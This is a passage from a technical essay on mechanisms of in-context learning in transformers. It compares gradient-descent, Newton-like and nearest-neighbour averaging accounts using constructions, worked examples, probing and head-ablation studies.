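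$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, y_i \approx \bar{y} + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \bar{y})\; x_i\cdot x_q$$

(Centring the outputs instead of the inputs gives the same sum.) The first term is the plain mean of the outputs, and only the small second term depends on the query.

A second head with the scale $-\beta$ returns the same mean minus the same correction. If the layer multiplies the first head by $\mu$ and the second by $-\mu$ and adds them, the mean cancels:

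$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{2\mu\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \bar{y})\; x_i\cdot x_q$$

This is one gradient step of size $2\mu\beta$ on the centred outputs. Its label weights sum to zero, and if the step size is positive, the weight is negative for every example whose dot product with the query is below average.

In the earlier two-example prompt, the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have the outputs 2 and 1, and the correct output for the query $(0, 1)$ is $-1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two heads return 1.475 and 1.525, both weighted averages of 1 and 2. Their difference is $-0.05$, and multiplying it by $\mu = 5$ gives a prediction of $-0.25$. One step is not enough to reach $-1$, but the prediction is already below 1, the lowest value such an average can take.

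The heads don't have to be extremely flat. With $\beta = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, which give the same step size, the prediction is $-0.23$. But at $\beta = 10$, each head puts nearly all its weight on one example, and the layer computes a multiple of the difference between two outputs.

### Opposed heads in trained models

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* reports that training produces this arrangement from random starting weights. The researchers trained one layer of softmax attention, without feed-forward networks, on noisy linear functions of five variables, with forty examples per prompt. Each position held both an input and its output, so the model didn't need an earlier head to pair them. The components of $w$ had variance 1/5, which gave the noiseless outputs a variance of 1, and the noise had variance 0.1.

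After training, two numbers described each head: the scale $\beta_h$ of its scores and the multiplier $\mu_h$ of its output. The paper also derives an approximate formula for the squared error relative to the noiseless answer:

$$\Bigl(1 - \sum_h \mu_h\beta_h\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{h,k}\mu_h\,\mu_k\, e^{d\,\beta_h\beta_k}$$

The first term measures how far the predictions fall short of the correct slope on average, and the second measures the error from chance variation between prompts. The table gives the trained values and the errors calculated from this formula. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

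| | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the scores | 0.52 | 0.13 and −0.13 |
| Multiplier of the output | 1.42 | 3.50 and −3.50 |
| Approximate error | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The one-head model is a kernel smoother whose result is multiplied by 1.42. It is also much more selective than the positive head of the two-head model. In the one-head model, an example whose dot product with the query is one standard deviation above average gets about ten times the weight of an example one standard deviation below. In the positive head, it gets only 1.8 times the weight.

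A single head can't attend almost equally to every example, because the mean output would be larger than the correction. With many normally distributed inputs, a head with scale $\beta$ returns about $\beta$ times the correct answer, so its multiplier should be near $1/\beta$, or 7.7 for $\beta = 0.13$. The mean of forty outputs varies by chance from prompt to prompt, and multiplying it by 7.7 would add an error of about 1.6, which is more than the error from always predicting zero. A second head cancels the mean, which removes this added error.

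With two heads, training favours flat attention. Among opposed heads, the approximate error is lowest when the scale of the scores shrinks towards zero and the multiplier grows to keep the step size fixed. The best step size in theory is 0.88, and the trained model's is 0.89. During training, the scale first rose and then fell, while the multiplier kept growing. The model therefore moved away from a nearest-neighbour search later in training, becoming less selective about which examples it used.

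Adding heads beyond two did not change the result. In a four-head model, two negative heads together balanced one positive head, and the fourth did almost nothing. All models with two or more heads had nearly the same error, close to that of one gradient step and somewhat above that of ridge regression.

The exponential in the softmax is not essential. The researchers replaced it with other functions that are roughly linear near zero, such as $1 + \tanh(x)$, and again found opposed heads, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01. When the inputs were correlated, the heads stayed opposed but compared inputs through a learned matrix, which adapts the gradient step to the correlations.

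Von Oswald and colleagues found the same cancellation earlier, in a two-head softmax layer trained on functions of ten variables. One softmax head could not match a gradient step. Adding a second head brought the layer much closer, but the match was still not exact.

Softmax attention has an advantage over linear attention because a softmax divides by the number of examples automatically, whereas a linear layer has to learn this division for one prompt length. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, the softmax models kept improving when prompts grew from 40 to 100 examples, while the linear model got worse.

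### Stacking gradient steps

With forty examples in twenty dimensions, one gradient step has an error of about 0.34 at best, compared with 0.0006 for Garg and colleagues' transformer, so the transformer's additional accuracy has to come from its depth.

Von Oswald and colleagues show how to stack steps in a transformer with linear attention. Each position holds an input and its output, except that the query's position has a zero in place of the output. For each position, a layer sums the outputs, weighted by the dot products of their inputs with that position's input. It then multiplies the sum by the step size and subtracts it from the position's output slot. After one layer, each slot holds its original value minus the prediction from the current estimate of $w$. The next layer repeats the operation on these remainders. Because the query's slot starts at zero, it accumulates the prediction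 with its sign reversed.

On the two-example prompt with a step size of 1, the slots change as follows.

| | Slot of $x_1$ | Slot of $x_2$ | Slot of the query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions match those of one and two gradient steps. No position stores the weight vector. The second layer combines the values 0.5 and $-1$, neither of which is an output in the prompt, so by the second layer the model can't be described as a weighted average of the prompt's outputs.

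The construction uses linear attention, but pairs of opposed softmax heads can approximate it. According to *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, a softmax layer with twice as many heads can approximate any linear attention layer, provided the vectors at the positions average to about zero.

There is strong evidence that a single linear layer learns this construction in training. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one on functions of ten variables with ten examples per prompt. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the hand-built ones, and a layer with weights halfway between the two had the same error. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. With its updates reduced to 75% of their size, the error fell steadily over fifty applications, as it did for gradient descent.

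Deeper models did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them by letting each layer change the inputs as well as the outputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\, x_j$$

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they spread most. If the sum of squared inputs is 5 in one direction and 1 in another, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 changes these sums to 1.25 and 0.81. Gradient descent then converges faster because a single step size suits both directions. A five-layer model matched this modified procedure almost perfectly once the researchers tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. The evidence is weaker for deep models than for one layer, though, because the error no longer stayed the same when trained and hand-built weights were mixed.

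Standard prompts place inputs and outputs at separate positions, so a model must first bring them together. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on such prompts, its error matched that of one gradient step, not two. The first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring position just before the error dropped to this level, which suggests it had learned to copy. The induction circuit begins with the same copying, but its second layer retrieves an output instead of computing a gradient step.

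### From gradient steps to least squares

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* gives constructions for standard transformer layers. One computes a gradient step on a single example with a fixed number of layers. The other adds one example to a ridge regression by means of the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse matrix without computing it again from scratch:

$$(A + x x^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1} x\, x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1} x}$$

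Here $A$ is symmetric and starts as $\lambda I$, so its inverse is known. With $\lambda = 1$, the two examples in the small prompt change the inverse as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the last matrix by $X^\top y = (3, 1)$ gives $(1, 0)$, the ridge estimate for this prompt.

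Trained models probably don't follow this construction literally. It needs a group of layers for every example, and a 16-layer model can't perform forty updates in sequence. It also needs vectors whose length grows with $d^2$, to hold the matrix. But in experiments, vectors of length 16 for eight variables and 32 for sixteen were enough to come close to ridge regression.

The same study varied the model's depth and compared its predictions with those of standard regression methods, on noiseless prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. The predictions of one-layer models were closest to those of one step of gradient descent. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more were closest to least squares.

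These labels name the closest rule on a short list. A single layer cannot both pair inputs with outputs and use the pairs, and even the closest rule fit the one-layer models poorly. Models with two to four layers were labelled "ridge regression", but they may be taking a few steps of gradient descent, which can give nearly the same predictions. The list included one step of gradient descent but not several. Either way, the predictions move towards least squares as depth increases, as one would expect if the layers refine an estimate.

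### Faster than gradient descent

Fu and colleagues examined this refinement inside a single 12-layer model trained on functions of twenty variables. They froze the model, trained a new linear readout for each layer, and compared the resulting predictions with successive steps of two algorithms. One was gradient descent. The other was Newton's method for inverting the matrix $S = X^\top X$, which improves an approximate inverse $M$ by the rule

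$$M \leftarrow 2M - M S M$$

and estimates the weight vector as $M X^\top y$. In each direction that the examples cover, one iteration squares the share of $w$ still missing. If 10% is missing, the next iterations leave 1%, 0.01% and 0.000001%. Gradient descent multiplies the missing share by a constant factor, so at best it would continue from 10% to 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

From the third layer to the ninth, each layer improved the predictions by about as much as three Newton iterations. Three iterations raise the remaining fraction of the error to its eighth power, and gradient descent must run for about eight times as many steps in total to do the same. The number of gradient steps needed to match the model therefore grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last layers essentially computed least squares.

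Fu and colleagues also trained and tested a transformer on inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the others, with new random directions for every prompt. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge on these prompts. The transformer's predictions matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, the same number as for ordinary inputs. The plateau that Garg and colleagues found on skewed inputs was therefore probably not a limit of the architecture.

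Fu and colleagues claim that the model approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. They do not single out Newton's method, because another fast algorithm, BFGS, showed the same steady correspondence with the layers.

They also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers. This shows that the method fits into the architecture, but it does not explain the measured speed. Twelve layers would allow only four iterations, and even after five the method is still far from least squares. The proof also uses a different form of attention, without a softmax or a mask.

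These results conflict less with those of von Oswald and colleagues than the titles of the two papers suggest. The deeper linear models use a modified gradient descent that changes the inputs from layer to layer, which already corrects for curvature, unlike plain gradient descent. Fu and colleagues note that later work found a variant of gradient descent that reaches second-order rates by approximating the inverse implicitly. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proposes such a variant as a plausible explanation for the Newton-like behaviour.

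### Reading the estimate inside the network

If a model estimates $w$, its internal vectors should contain traces of the calculation. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* looked for these traces with probes, small networks trained to recover a chosen quantity from a frozen model's internal vectors. On a task with four variables, it probed for the sum of the products $x_i y_i$ and for the least-squares weight vector.

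The probes could recover the sum from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12, the order in which a regression procedure would compute them. For prompts with up to four examples, the probes drew mainly on the position of the latest output, where a model that updates its estimate with each example would keep the result. For both quantities, a probe with a hidden layer worked better than a linear one, so the model does not store them in the simple form that the constructions use.

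This nonlinearity makes the result harder to interpret, because a flexible probe may do part of the calculation itself. As a control, the researchers probed a model trained with the same weight vector in every prompt, and the probes recovered the sum of products much less well. But that model did not need to retain any information about the examples. The control therefore shows that the ordinary model keeps such information, but not how much of the regression the probe performs.

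*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) notes that probing reveals what information is present in a model, not necessarily what the model relies on. This would be true even of a perfect probe. Gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use the sum of products, so finding it does not identify the algorithm, though it is mild evidence against averaging nearby outputs, which requires neither this sum nor an estimate of $w$.

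Attention weights are also hard to interpret. In *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (2026), Shen, Cloninger and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions of five variables whose weight vectors all lay in one fixed plane. They compared the last layer's attention scores with the weights that two rules give to the example labels when comparing inputs only within that plane. The average correlation was 0.66 for least squares and 0.64 for a kernel smoother. Both correlations varied by about 0.25 from prompt to prompt, so the 0.02 difference does not favour either rule.

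Opposed heads show why a correlation may fail to distinguish smoothing from regression. The weights of a nearly flat positive head are a constant plus a multiple of the gradient step's label weights. They therefore correlate almost perfectly with the weights of a regression rule, although the head on its own is a smoother. Whether the layer computes a regression depends on whether another head subtracts the constant, which a correlation can't show because constants don't affect it.

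### Changing the estimate instead of reading it

A stronger test is to change an internal quantity and measure the effect on the prediction. The standard technique, activation patching, runs a model on two prompts and copies an internal vector from one run into the other. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) contrasts this with probing, which measures only correlation. The probes and retrained readouts used on the deep regression models do not intervene in this way. In the nearest equivalent, von Oswald and colleagues replaced the trained weights of a single linear layer with partly hand-built ones, and the error stayed the same.

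For a one-layer model with opposed heads, the error formula predicts that deleting the negative head would raise the error from 0.12 to about 0.67, because the mean output would no longer cancel. If the positive head were making the predictions by averaging similar examples, deleting the negative head should matter much less.

In a deep model, an experimenter could use two prompts with the same inputs but different hidden vectors, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and enough examples to determine both. The patch would replace the part of the internal vectors that appears to encode $w_B$ with the corresponding part from the other run. If later layers use this part as the weight vector, the prediction for any query should change by

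$$(w_A - w_B)\cdot x_q$$

If the patched vectors instead carry outputs that a later head averages, the change should be $(w_A - w_B)\cdot m$, where $m$ is the weighted mean of the example inputs. Tripling the query would triple the first change, but this one could not grow in the same way because $m$ always stays within the convex hull of the example inputs.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, patching can mislead because the copied vector may not fit its new context, a second circuit may do the same job, or the patch may change several correlated quantities at once. The last problem is especially serious here because the sum of products and the weight vector both change whenever the hidden function does. To separate them, the experimenter could choose two prompts with different inputs but the same sum of products, so that only the weight vector differs.

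## Tasks on which averaging similar examples does fit

Averaging predicts some functions well and others badly. For outputs that follow any function $f$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of an average whose label weights $a_i$ depend only on the inputs is

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i\,[f(x_i) - f(x_q)]\Big)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2$$

The first term is small if the examples with most of the weight have nearly the same output as the query. The noise term is small if many examples share the weight. Averaging therefore works well when nearby inputs have similar outputs and the prompt contains many of them. Many tasks meet both conditions, unlike learning a linear function of twenty variables from forty examples, which meets neither.

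### Training on the label of the nearest example

A model should learn to copy its nearest neighbour if nothing else reduces the training error. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, study a task of this kind. The inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1. In the simplest case, each label is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, unrelated to its input, and the correct answer is by definition the label of the example nearest to the query. The other labels contain no information about this answer, so an average that gives the nearest example a weight of $a_*$ has an expected squared error of

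$$(1 - a_*)^2 + \sum_{i \neq *} a_i^2$$

The error is zero only if the nearest example gets all the weight.

The model is a single softmax head with a fixed value matrix, so it can only average labels. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a suitable starting point brings its error to zero. Only two numbers matter during training. One keeps attention away from the query's own position, and the other is the scale $\xi$ of the dot products between inputs. On this sphere, a dot product equals 1 minus half the squared distance. If the nearest example's squared distance from the query is smaller than another's by $\delta$, its weight is $e^{\xi\delta/2}$ times as large. For $\delta = 0.1$, the factor is 2.7 at $\xi = 20$ and about 148 at $\xi = 100$. Training keeps increasing $\xi$, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

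Simulations with 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions gave the same result from random starting weights, though training took longer with more examples or dimensions. The trained head also copies the nearest example's label when the labels follow some other rule, as long as the inputs stay on the sphere and the nearest example is clearly closer than any with a different label. Given a linear function, it would return the nearest example's output, which is usually wrong. A model trained on linear functions does not copy the nearest example, so the same kind of network can learn different rules from different training data.

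A majority vote among several neighbours is harder for a single head. Suppose the nearest example has the label $-1$ and the next two have $+1$, so that 3-NN predicts $+1$. With a sharp softmax, the nearest example gets most of the weight and the head predicts $-1$. With a flat softmax, more distant examples can outweigh all three. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that, if distances can be close enough together, no choice of parameters makes a one-layer softmax transformer correct on every prompt in a single pass. As its title indicates, such a model can learn the rule if it produces intermediate results before its answer.

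Attention seems to help on nearest-neighbour tasks. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained several architectures on prompts of 100 points, each ten bits long. The first 20 points had random labels, and every later point had the label that the nearest-neighbour rule gives. On the last point, the transformer was 100% accurate, compared with 85.5% for Hyena, the convolutional network that matched it on linear regression. Two recurrent models scored about 80%.

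### How steepness and noise set the window

When nearby outputs are similar but not identical, averaging several neighbours cancels some of the noise that would remain if only one were copied. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* examines how wide a window of neighbours a softmax head learns to use. The relevant property of the functions is their steepness $L$, the most an output can change per unit of distance.

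A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the head averages all examples within a radius $r$ of the query, and the inputs fill a space of $D$ dimensions. The outputs in the window differ from the correct one by up to about $Lr$, and the number of examples in it is roughly proportional to $n r^D$. The squared error is then of the order of

$$L^2 r^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\, r^D}$$

which is smallest when

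$$r \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n L^2}\right)^{1/(D+2)}$$

The best window is narrower for steeper functions and longer prompts, and wider when there is more noise. On the sphere in five dimensions, whose surface has $D = 4$, making the functions ten times steeper should shrink the window's radius by a factor of about 2.2. At the extremes, the best window includes every example if the function is constant and only the nearest if the function changes abruptly from one example to the next.

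The paper proves bounds of this type for the best possible attention head. Its experiments in five dimensions agree with these bounds. Training produced sharper attention for steeper functions and longer prompts, and flatter attention for noisier outputs.

The head learned the steepness of its training functions but not their form. The researchers trained separate heads on linear functions with an intercept, on functions made of two straight pieces, and on cosine waves, all with a maximum steepness of 1. With 200 examples per prompt, each head did about equally well on all three kinds. But heads trained on cosine waves ten times steeper or flatter did much worse on the original cosine waves than the head trained on linear functions.

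So a head trained on linear functions can learn to average neighbours. This doesn't conflict with the results in twenty dimensions, because the experiment again fixed the value matrix. The single head had to return a weighted average of the outputs, and training could change only how widely it averaged. Models without these limits learn to subtract one average from another.

On other functions, a softmax head can predict better than linear attention. Linear attention predicts from the products $x_i y_i$. For a V-shaped function such as $f(x) = |w \cdot x|$, the inputs $x$ and $-x$ have the same output, so their products cancel and the layer learns almost nothing from the prompt. The paper proves that on functions made of two straight pieces, the error of linear attention stays above a fixed multiple of $L^2$ however many examples there are, while the softmax head's error keeps falling.

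### When smoothness is all the functions share

Averaging is close to the best possible method if a model knows only that the functions are smooth. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, consider inputs that lie on a curved surface of $d$ dimensions within a larger space. They prove that with enough training functions of limited steepness, a transformer's squared error on new ones falls roughly as

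$$n^{-2/(d+2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, no other rule can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions. The rate depends on the dimension of the surface and not on the number of coordinates, so inputs with a thousand coordinates can still be easy if they lie along a curve.

At this rate, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many examples on a curve, 100 times as many on a two-dimensional surface, and 100 billion times as many in twenty dimensions. Linear functions are smooth too, but a model trained only on them can use the much stronger assumption of linearity, as least squares does.

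The proof relies on a five-layer transformer that computes a kernel smoother exactly. Its first four layers compute the squared distance from the query to each example, and a softmax head in the fifth uses these distances as scores. The construction uses a different form of attention in its early layers and does not show what training would produce.

For evidence about training, the researchers compared the last layer's attention scores with the weights of a Gaussian smoother, using functions defined on an ordinary sphere. The average correlation was 0.86 with four examples and 0.67 with 32. These correlations support averaging less than they seem to, because correlations among four numbers are often high by chance, and they can't show whether a second head subtracts the first head's average. Every function was also a mixture of the same ten wave patterns, so a regression on those patterns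 could find it exactly from ten suitable examples. The researchers also sorted some of GPT-2's attention scores from highest to lowest and found that the curve resembled a kernel, but sorting any set of scores this way produces a falling curve.

Reaching the best possible rate does not identify the mechanism either. In *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers can reach it on classification tasks, up to logarithmic factors, and that multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, can too.

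### Classification removes the limit on averages

An average of the example labels cannot fall outside their range. This often makes averaging fail on linear functions, but it hardly matters in classification. If the labels are 0 and 1 and both occur in the prompt, the correct answer is always among them. The average can serve as the probability of label 1, and it only has to fall on the correct side of one half for the classification to be correct.

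In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) show that averaging can work well under these conditions. They started from TabICL, a transformer that classifies table rows using other, labelled rows as examples. They replaced its final network with an explicit smoother, so that every prediction is a weighted average of the example labels, and trained the model further. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed about as well as existing models of this kind. One version uses plain $k$-NN, so a user can see exactly which rows determined a prediction.

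The transformer first uses the labels of the examples to turn every row into a new vector, and the model measures distances between these vectors rather than between the original rows. In terms of the averaging account, the model is a smoother that adapts to the prompt. Most of the learning may take place in the new vectors. If the transformer places rows with the same label close together, even a simple vote among neighbours will give the correct answer. The experiment shows that averaging labels in the last step is enough for good classification, but not that unmodified models work this way.

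Predicting from the nearest neighbours in the original inputs works much less well on many classification tasks. Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers on Boolean functions, which take a list of bits and output 0 or 1. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on the last point of a prompt.

| Task | Bits | Points | Nearest neighbour | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (1 only if certain bits have set values) | 28 | 70 | 81.3 | 100.0 |
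| Majority vote | 28 | 100 | 67.8 | 91.5 |
| Parity of 2 bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1) | 10 | 140 | 81.7 | 53.7 |
| Label of the nearest example | 10 | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On conjunctions and majority votes, the transformers must be doing something better than comparing whole inputs. Most of the input bits are irrelevant to a conjunction, but they still affect the distance between inputs.

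The parity result is evidence against averaging for a different reason. Ten bits allow only 1,024 possible inputs, so about three quarters of queries have an example that differs from them in at most one bit. That bit is usually one of the eight irrelevant ones, so the neighbour's label is usually correct. Copying the nearest neighbour's label would have been 82% accurate, but the transformer scored little better than chance. It evidently does not fall back on neighbours whenever it fails to find a better method, even though the same architecture learns the nearest-neighbour rule perfectly when training requires it.

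### Nearest neighbours in language models

Training a language model on text might also produce a nearest-neighbour circuit. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested this by freezing all the internal weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and training only new input and output layers on the nearest-neighbour task. The model reached near-perfect accuracy. Some of its attention heads attended to the label of the example closest to the current input, as a fuzzy induction head would. A frozen network of the same size with random weights did little better than chance, so the ability must come mostly from GPT-2's training on text.

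On conjunctions, the frozen GPT-2 was somewhat more accurate than the nearest-neighbour rule but far less accurate than a fully trained transformer. The researchers then gave conjunctions and majority votes to larger language models as plain text, without further training. With up to seven bits, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B were all at least as accurate as the nearest-neighbour rule. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the rule even with 15 bits. These scores are compatible with averaging under a learned similarity, but they don't establish it, because two methods can be equally accurate and still make different predictions.

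In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct a language model's individual predictions from its attention. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, labelled examples of tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each of the model's 448 attention heads, they weighted each example by the attention it received, added up the weights for each label and chose the label with the largest total.

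On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the best head's choice agreed with GPT-J's answer in 86% or 89% of cases (the paper gives both figures). Agreement was 73% to 84% on four other two-label tasks and 63% on MNLI, which has three labels. The best heads also tended to attend to examples for which the model, given the text alone, would predict similar next words.

This is the most direct evidence for averaging in a language model, but it has several weaknesses. Choosing the best of 448 heads raises the agreement, and the paper doesn't report how often a constant answer would agree with the model. That figure matters most for the three tweet tasks, where GPT-J's own accuracy was only 52% to 54%. If the model mostly repeated one label, a head that mostly attended to that label would agree with the model without comparing any examples. The method also records only which label wins, so it can't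 show that the model computes an average. The researchers also didn't alter the heads to see whether the predictions changed.

Han and colleagues' theory supports a looser claim than averaging. They model text as the output of a process with hidden states and prove that, with many examples, the best prediction approaches a sum of labels weighted by similarity. The similarity is a dot product that includes an inverse covariance matrix, like the label weights of least squares. It can therefore be negative, so the rule is not a kernel smoother in the strict sense. An average of random labels would also be random, yet language models often perform well with random labels in the prompt. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain this, or why predictions depend on the order of the examples.

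### Removing the heads

Removing heads is a better test of whether a model relies on them. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, identified the induction heads in Llama-3-8B by their attention on repeated random tokens. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with averages from unrelated text, so that those outputs carried no information about the prompt. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

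One task was to recognise sequences of letters such as "X H X H". With ten examples, the full model was 91.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing 1% of heads reduced accuracy to 59.7% if they were induction heads and to 85.9% if they were chosen at random.

Another task tests fuzzy matching by having the model label pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The prompt never repeats a word from the query in the same role, so copying after an exact match can't solve the task. Removing 3% of heads reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4% when they were induction heads and to 98.3% when they were random heads. When the researchers kept the induction heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens, accuracy fell to 82.2%, more than half of the drop caused by removing them. This supports Olsson and colleagues' conjecture that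 induction heads complete patterns even when items are only similar.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reach a different conclusion about few-shot tasks in general. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples share. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer increased.

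The two kinds of head are mostly distinct, but heads that score high on one measure also tend to score high on the other. To separate their effects, the researchers removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, measuring accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

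Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this overlap, so some of the heads they removed may have mattered because those heads also encoded the task. They also used different tasks, which could explain part of the disagreement. Overlap is a weaker explanation for the result of blocking only one pattern of attention, although that blocking would also prevent a head from reading the labels for any other purpose.

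Function vectors are difficult to reconcile with averaging. When researchers add one to a model's computation on a prompt without examples, the model performs the corresponding task, even though it has no example outputs to average. In this respect, a function vector resembles the estimated weight vector $\hat{w}$ in regression.

Averaging may still help this ability develop. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training and change later, but they found no heads that changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism.

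The two kinds of head also affect different measures of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much prediction error falls over the course of a text. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this fall more than removing the other kind did. Some of the apparent conflict over what drives in-context learning therefore comes from using the same term for two abilities.

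### The same model on labels and on lines

The informal GPT-3 experiments that prompted the forum comment about $k$-NN included both classification and regression. In nine classification tasks with two input variables and 50 examples each, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 82% for 5-NN and 62% for logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line. On a task that no straight line can solve, GPT-3 scored 70%, 5-NN 90% and logistic regression 48%, so GPT-3 was not simply fitting a line. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, GPT-3 and 5-NN both scored 95.7%, but logistic regression scored 96.3%, so those results don't show whether GPT-3 was averaging similar examples or fitting a line.

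GPT-3 behaved differently on noisy linear functions. One prompt used the function $24x + 95$, noise with a standard deviation of 250, and example inputs from 30 to 70. For queries between 0 and 100, the predictions continued the trend on both sides of the examples, though less accurately farther out. An average of nearby outputs would have levelled off. At an input of 0, the true value is 95, whereas the true values for the examples are all above 800. On quadratic functions, GPT-3 extrapolated well in one case and poorly in another. These are only a few plots, but they fit the general pattern, since GPT-3 came close to $k$-NN where neighbours share labels and departed from it where the answer lay beyond the examples.

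More recent tests, including Lin's with Nemotron-120B, have not settled which rule language models use on numbers, and a model may use different rules for different prompts. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained a transformer on conjunctions and began half the prompts with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that together identify the function completely. The trained model made perfect use of these sequences when they were present and learned more slowly from random examples when they were not. Models trained on only one kind of prompt could not do both. A language model could likewise rely on neighbours' labels in one prompt and extend a trend in another.
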